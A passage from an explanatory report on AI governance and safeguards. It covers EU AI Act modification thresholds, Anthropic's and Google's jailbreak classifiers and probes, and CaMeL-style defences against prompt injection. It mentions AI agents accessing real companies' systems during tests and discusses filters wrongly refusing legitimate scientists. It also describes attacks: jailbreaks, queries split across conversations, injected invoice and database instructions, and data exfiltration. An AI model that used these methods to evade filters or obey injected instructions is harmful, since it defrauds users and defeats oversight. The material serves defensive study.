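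This comes much closer to the Commission's principle, since a model displays its generality and capabilities in use. It could detect the effect of the 300 examples that weakened a model's refusals and exclude a long training run that changed very little. But somebody has to choose the tests and decide how large a difference counts, and a small company would have to run them on both versions of the model. The tests could miss a change that appears only in unusual circumstances. The tester would also have to keep the system prompt and tools the same, since they affect behaviour too.

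A regulator could instead list the kinds of modification that count as substantial. The list could include changes that do a lot of damage with little compute, such as training a model to stop refusing, and a company could check it before starting work. But new techniques appear quickly, and two companies can reach the same result by different methods when only one is on the list. A regulator could combine the list with the compute threshold, so that meeting either criterion would make a company a provider. That would close the most obvious gap in the European rule, which misses harmful changes that use little compute, without requiring every firm that fine-tunes on invoices to run a set of tests. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability for damage, but Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* examines how modifying a general-purpose model affects both a company's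 liability and its duties under the AI Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) instead sets a threshold for total compute. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore count as a frontier model.

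This is closer to the European count for systemic risk than to the one-third rule. It determines whether a model is large enough for the law to cover, and it prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by moving training into later stages, but it does not establish how much a modification must change a model to make it a new one. SB 53 requires a fresh transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but sets no numerical threshold for it, so developers have to make the kind of judgement that the Commission tried to spare them.

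### Enforcement and agents in late 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

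*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who wrote it and is a lawyer for model providers, took the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for a general-purpose model and for systemic risk. That expectation would also give companies that modify models a reason to keep a record of the compute they use.

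The one-third threshold is in the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. The Commission's page for the guidelines still offers the version of 18 July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, the matching fallback for modifiers would also rise.

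Legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also changed who supervises AI systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions include some systems used by police and financial institutions. National authorities supervise most other systems.

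The accounts assistant would therefore have two supervisors, the AI Office for the developer's model and a national authority for the vendor's system. If the vendor exceeded the one-third threshold, it would become the provider of both the modified model and the system built on it, and the AI Office would presumably supervise both.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. It presents these views on agents as "only preliminary". Nothing in that guidance makes an agent's tools or harness count towards the one-third threshold.

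Incidents involving AI agents tested the reach of the Commission's powers soon after it gained them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a Google security test, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Legal experts questioned how far the Act extends in such cases. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement.

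The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's broad view of a model's life may still bring some of these models under the Act. If a company tests an unreleased version that comes from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale, the guidelines treat the two as one model, and the provider's duties cover both. If the model comes from a new pre-training run, its developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but most other duties apply only once the company places the model on the market. The guidelines count internal use as placing it on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

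## Anthropic's classifiers on the text entering and leaving Claude

Anthropic filters what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back, as the European code of practice suggests. The filters are classifiers, components trained to score text as allowed or not. The first design, which Anthropic published in January 2025, was meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

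Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get around the training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, the worst kind, which use a single strategy to get detailed answers to almost every harmful question in a subject. They reasoned that a non-expert has to get many steps right and can't recognise a wrong answer, so an occasional leak helps much less than a jailbreak that works reliably.

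Sharma and colleagues give a simple calculation, meant only to illustrate this. Suppose a process has 50 steps, a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Someone with an unfiltered model would complete the process about 8% of the time. An attacker as good as the study's best tester might get full answers past the classifiers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers for the rest. That lowers the average chance per step to 77%, and the chance of finishing to about 2 in a million. Real steps are not independent, and a person who fails at one can ask again, so the calculation probably overstates how well the classifiers work.

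### A written list and two classifiers

The design starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons forbids topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and allows topics such as common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. The allowed topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to flag all chemistry.

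A version of Claude without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic's software translates, paraphrases and disguises the remaining examples so that the classifiers learn to recognise a subject in many forms. A third model invents new attacks for the classifiers to train on, and Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors. Because the labels come from the list, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new data.

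The training produces two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it is generated and, at every token, estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Waiting for the full answer before showing it would be safer, but people expect a chatbot's text to appear as the model generates it. Users can therefore see some of the text before the software stops an answer. In a test with 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases the output classifier acted too late to hold back harmful information.

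### Two systems behind the 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of the classifiers by offering up to $15,000 to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a practical product.

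The small increases in compute and refusals come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of allowed topics, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and needed 23.7% more compute. Most of the extra compute went to reading the input a second time, since the average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

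People therefore spent thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one that produced the 0.38% figure. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is much lower than 44% but more than four times 0.38%.

During red-teaming, the output classifier correctly flagged harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through. The report of this incident at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The fault broke the old rule that every access must go through the guard, and a better classifier would not have prevented the leak.

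### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic's further testing exposed two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) attributes to classifying input and output separately. Some requests could be recognised as harmful only once Claude started to answer, and some harmful answers looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the request.

These attacks also made Claude less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the wide gap between the two attacks implies that someone could find a third that reduces Claude's capability less.

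Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens alongside the prompt. Anthropic's existing input classifier could already do this without special training. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger classifier now had to read the output.

To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a smaller classifier as a first stage. It checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there only triggers the second check.

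If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the first stage uses about a third of a unit. Averaged over all exchanges, the first stage uses 0.33 units and the second 0.1, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of that saving, because the updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute threefold.

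### A probe on the model's activations

Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe, which needs no language model of its own. It reuses the activations that every layer of Claude's network computes for each token. If ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers at token *t*, the probe calculates

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The score zₜ can be any number, and the function σ turns it into a probability pₜ between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful.

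A single odd token can produce a high score, so in training the probe uses an average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2, for example, the average is about −1.4, and the probe does not raise an alarm. Harmful passages usually keep the score high over many tokens. In deployment, Anthropic replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

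Training has a further difficulty, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

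wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all scored positions in the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm costs it a great deal. That suits a filter that stops the whole answer as soon as it triggers.

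The probe needs about two operations for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model, for which they count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, the model's forward pass takes about 54 billion operations, roughly 143,000 times as many as the probe. Even a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. The probe needs so few only because the model has already processed the text.

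On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other more often, so combining them helped less. One weakness is that Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture of the two scores on the same data they used to test it, although an even split did nearly as well. They also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, and the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did.

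In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second-stage classifier, which is also based on Haiku 4.5. For these, the software combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which used the most of any design, and about 29 times less than the original pair. If that pair still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

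### What the red-teamers found

For each design, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk failure if it produces answers to at least six of them that are at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Compute, relative to the first system | Real traffic refused or flagged |
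|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The table also allows a fairer comparison than the paper's introduction, which sets the new 0.05% against the 0.38% of 2025 even though the two figures come from different measurements. On production traffic, the original pair refused 0.073%, so the improvement is real but modest. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade had refused, and its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

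The falling failure rates are weaker evidence than they appear that the newer system is also more robust, because there were so few failures. The red-teamers found one in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. If the two systems were equally weak, one failure or none would still occur about 15% of the time. The test conditions also changed. By the end, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000, had replaced half the questions, and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

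The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks had done so against the original pair of classifiers, and one, which took 100 hours to discover, had done so against the exchange classifier.

The most important caveat, given in a footnote, is that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had found none that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a well-funded attacker might do better. The final system's result has the same limitation because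 it comes from the same kind of programme.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google developed a similar design for a different danger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input. These requests are hard to filter because they can look very much like requests to defend a system, or like ordinary programming.

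They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. For example, a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss 200 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 100,000, because they make up only 0.2% of the average. One of their new designs, MultiMax, takes the highest token score under each of several learned scoring rules and adds these scores together, so harmless text can't dilute them. Training directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers had a cut-off at 20,000 tokens, so it could not show how well Anthropic's probe works on much longer texts.

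Kramár and colleagues at Google also combined a probe with a language model. Anthropic's system sends every exchange above a threshold to the second stage. In Google's, the probe alone classifies exchanges that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and the language model checks only the uncertain ones. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in user-facing Gemini products.

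The agreement between the two laboratories is good evidence that probes reduce the compute needed for filtering to a practical level, though it is not fully independent, since Google built on Anthropic's earlier work. Google is much more pessimistic about robustness. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter, and they cite research suggesting that this may be impossible. The results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's attackers had a harder task. Google tested whether an input filter could recognise a prompt, while Anthropic tested whether people could get detailed answers to most of a list of questions past a system that also read the output.

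### What current Claude models ship with

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity and for large-scale distillation by competitors, and extended its weapons classifiers to most of biology and chemistry. One reason was that well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research. The other was that the model had become so capable at real scientific work that classifiers limited to a narrow list of weapons questions would miss too much. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answered flagged requests, which had previously been refused, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

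Anthropic also offers the same weights under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed for approved customers. The two products are one model in two systems under the test that Sun and colleagues proposed for separating models from systems. Their differences, including in how dangerous they are, come from the components around the model.

An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the filters in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic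 argued that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic has since loosened the filters. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the biology constitution in August with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that cybersecurity interventions fell by roughly 60% per session for some users. Anthropic also allowed the next version, Fable 5.1, to do some searching for vulnerabilities in source code.

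The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 instead, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has also used a two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage for GPT-5 as a fast classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak.

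### Wrongly refused users and missed attacks

Each of these classifiers has a threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but also refuses more legitimate users. Anthropic sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One benefit is that a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which were never dangerous.

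Even when a system refuses very few requests, almost all of its refusals can be mistakes. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A system that flags 0.05% of traffic flags 50 exchanges in every 100,000, so at least 49 of those 50 are flagged by mistake. Some users are also flagged by mistake more often than others. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every day, while a novelist may never trigger it. Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general. Even if the overall rate is 0.05%, it can therefore be much higher among the people with the best reasons to ask.

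The August update left some of those people out. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. Cybersecurity has the same problem, since an incident responder studying a break-in may need the same information as the intruder. Refusals also cost Anthropic business. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

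Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, and the August update was apparently such an improvement. Anthropic found that the retrained classifier still generally caught the harmful and dual-use research requests it was meant to catch, but Anthropic gave no figure for misses to compare with the 85%. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from more accurate classification rather than a more permissive list.

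The text of a question about a virus often doesn't show whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist wrote it, and in those cases a classifier can't tell from the text. Anthropic's verification programmes get around this by approving customers based on checks of their organisation. This helps established laboratories more than students, independent researchers and small firms, who may have more trouble proving what they do.

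### Harm that no single exchange reveals

An exchange classifier checks only one conversation at a time, so someone could split a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless, ask them in separate conversations, and combine the answers without the model's help. Red-teamers tried versions of this in 2025. A filter that covers almost all of biology leaves fewer harmless-looking pieces to collect, but it also refuses everyone else who asks for the same information.

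Since June 2026, Anthropic has also stored all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that no single exchange would reveal. The same policy covers any future models of similar ability. Anthropic may find such an attack only after the person has received the answers, and customers have to accept that it keeps confidential text it might otherwise have deleted.

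### A theoretical limit on filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also proved a similar result for outputs that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

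These proofs show only what can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in the proofs are contrived, and nobody has shown that Claude or Gemini resembles them. But Ball and colleagues argue that in cryptography, flaws that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network.

The result about prompts is awkward for companies because the proof depends on the filter using much less compute than the model, which is the kind of filter they want. A filter as capable as the model would avoid the result, but it would take far more compute to run, and someone would have to make sure that it could be trusted. The proofs also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A probe has that access, so the proofs do not rule out a successful one, but they do not show that a probe would succeed,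 especially one that only adds up weighted activations.

Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks probably impossible. It aims for filters that make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Ball and colleagues' theorems are compatible with that aim, since they don't cover how much effort it takes to attack a particular real system.

### Subjects outside the list

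The classifiers block only the subjects that Anthropic has listed. A forged invoice that leads the accounts assistant to pay a thief contains nothing about pathogens or software exploits, so the classifiers would let it through. A longer list would not help, because the same payment request can be harmless or harmful depending on where the account number came from. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to judge the actions of its programming agent, Claude Code.

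## CaMeL: deciding tool calls by where their data came from

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", records where data such as an account number came from, which an ordinary harness does not do. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They changed the software around the model so that emails never reach the model that chooses the tools, rather than training a model to ignore instructions in them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until this paper.

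### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it call one.

This separation protects the choice of tools but not the data that go into them. An attacker who cannot add a payment might still change the account number in one the user requested. CaMeL therefore also has the planning model write its whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues,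 2026) describes both additions in detail.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe a value and grant no rights. Permission to call a tool comes from policies, which are Python functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. A policy receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or refuse the call, with a reason.

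The list of permitted readers prevents leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. The agent has read one message that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

### The invoice as a program

For the accounts assistant, the planning model sees only the employee's request to pay the invoice that the paper supplier emailed that morning. It might write this plan:

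```
email    = find_email(sender="paper supplier", date="today")
invoice  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
supplier = look_up_supplier("paper supplier")
make_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount,
             on_file=supplier.account)
```

The vendor's policy for the payment tool could be:

```
refuse unless on_file comes only from the supplier records
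refuse unless account equals on_file
refuse unless amount is at most £5,000
```

Suppose a thief has put a different account number in the email. The quarantined model copies it into `invoice`, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the email. The number on file is labeled as coming from the supplier records. When the interpreter reaches the last line of the plan, the policy blocks the call because the two numbers differ, so the bank never receives a request. This works even if the quarantined model fails to detect the fraud.

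A policy based only on labels would refuse any account number from an email, including the right one. The plan could avoid this by ignoring the emailed number and paying the account on file. The amount has no such substitute, because only the invoice states it. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source, which would stop the assistant from paying any emailed invoice. A cap on the amount is more practical but cruder. It would catch a bill altered from £1,840 to £18,400 but miss one altered to £2,840.

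### What the email can still change

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL guarantees the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. For example, if the plan sends large invoices to a manager and pays small ones directly, the amount in an emailed invoice determines which happens. Text in the email can't make the agent delete the email or pay a second account, because the plan includes neither action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design formally and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

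The guarantee does not cover accuracy. If the employee asks for a summary of the email, the summary may be false, and the interpreter has no consequential tool call to refuse. A permitted value can also be wrong. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance agent that reports three cycles of remaining life for a healthy machine. The firm replaces a good part even though the sources and permissions are all in order.

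CaMeL's guarantees about data also depend on somebody having written a policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies. The guarantee about the plan still applies in that setup, but an accounts assistant without data policies would pay money into the thief's account. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) compared several designs, including their own, and found that all of them allowed practical attacks when the policy checks were switched off. Because policies apply to declared tool calls, a tool that runs scripts also needs a further monitor beneath it.

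Formal proofs need the same careful reading. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, from November 2026, compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. The agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker can only make it take actions that some outside text could also make the reference agent take. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent obeys an injected order to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, it violates relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. Obeying an injected order to change the payee to Mallory doesn't violate the property, because an ordinary invoice could have named Mallory and the reference agent would have paid it.

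A correct, computer-checked proof can therefore leave a firm vulnerable to the most common kind of invoice fraud. The plan can prevent this by having the reference agent take the account from the supplier record. Then no invoice can redirect its payment, and a changed payee counts as a violation.

The same work treats leaks separately from integrity. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put a user's data into the web address of an image. Copilot's answers contained such images even without the attack, so relative integrity held while the data leaked.

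### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo*, an earlier project by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They wrote 97 tasks for an agent in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. One banking task is to pay a bill from a file. They also wrote 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and planted them in the emails, files and web pages that the tools return. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. A later version adds attack goals for office work, raising the number to 949.

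Ordinary code checks the state of the simulated inboxes and bank accounts afterwards, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model grading it. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how many attacks achieve the attacker's goal.

CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, according to Arunkumar and colleagues, but results for particular models are lower. The GPT-4o figures in the table below are CaMeL's published results, which Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues quoted in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) because they could not fully reproduce them. The other two rows are from *Trident* (2026), which reran CaMeL with the policies its developers had written for AgentDojo.

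| Model | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another adapted run, in which CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks and none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

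Some of the spread probably comes from preparation. CaMeL's planner has to write code that parses a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs the output format, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't give. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats by hand, as CaMeL's developers had done. The choice of model also matters, since a model that programs poorly writes plans that fail.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced CaMeL, reports medians of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Trident* reports a similar increase in cost with GPT-4.1, from 1.2 cents a run without CaMeL to 3.4 cents with it.

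The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack with no defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero with GPT-4o by having a second model clean each tool result before the agent read it, and the agent still solved 74% of the tasks. They concluded that AgentDojo's attacks were too weak. However, the cleaning model reads the attacker's text, and only testing supports its score. CaMeL's zero is also supported by an argument that holds however clever the attack is, at least for the choice of tools.

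### When one agent instructs another

That argument assumes a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2: a coordinator, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent messages. A user asked the group to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address because of an instruction planted in the database.

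Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner trusts any request from its caller. The text lost its label when it passed between them, and the messaging agent became the kind of confused deputy Hardy described. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents can fail in this way if even one tool returns untrusted text.

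Their remedy is to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the contents of the data channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded against five undefended models, 0.2% against separate CaMeL agents and none against agents with the two channels. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had crossed a boundary between agents.

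They also measured the loss of usefulness on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Separate CaMeL agents had a completion rate 21.6 percentage points lower than undefended ones, averaged over five models, but only 13.4 points lower with the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the second channel lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. Stronger models evidently handle CaMeL's restrictions better, though 13 points is still a large loss.

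### Work that depends on what the agent reads

A planner cannot write out the steps in advance if the steps are in the email. It can predict the calls needed to pay the paper supplier's invoice, but not those needed to deal with whatever the suppliers have asked for this morning. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data contain, and data-dependent otherwise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) accepts that two-model designs cannot solve tasks whose required actions appear only in untrusted data.

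This is the main objection to CaMeL, and one reply is to accept the limit. In 2025, eleven researchers proposed several designs of this kind. They wrote that these designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). An accounts assistant that handles a few kinds of job may lose little by this, but a general office assistant would lose much of its purpose. Several later systems try to recover some of the flexibility.

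FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model picks one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can query a quarantined model about the text, but the answer must follow a fixed format, such as yes or no. The planner can also read the text itself, but the context then counts as untrusted and the policies block consequential tools. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under enforced policies.

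Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework in May 2026. A developer labels each source of data and declares which tools refuse untrusted input. For example, an agent that has read a public bug report can then write files only if a person approves. Any source the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. This default is dangerous, and Microsoft has asked users whether to reverse it. Microsoft is also testing such labels on GitHub's tool server and on some of its own workplace tools.

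*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read everything and restricts its tools instead. A model drafts rules from the user's request, such as permission to search for emails from one sender, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the permissions take effect at once. Someone must approve any others. On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

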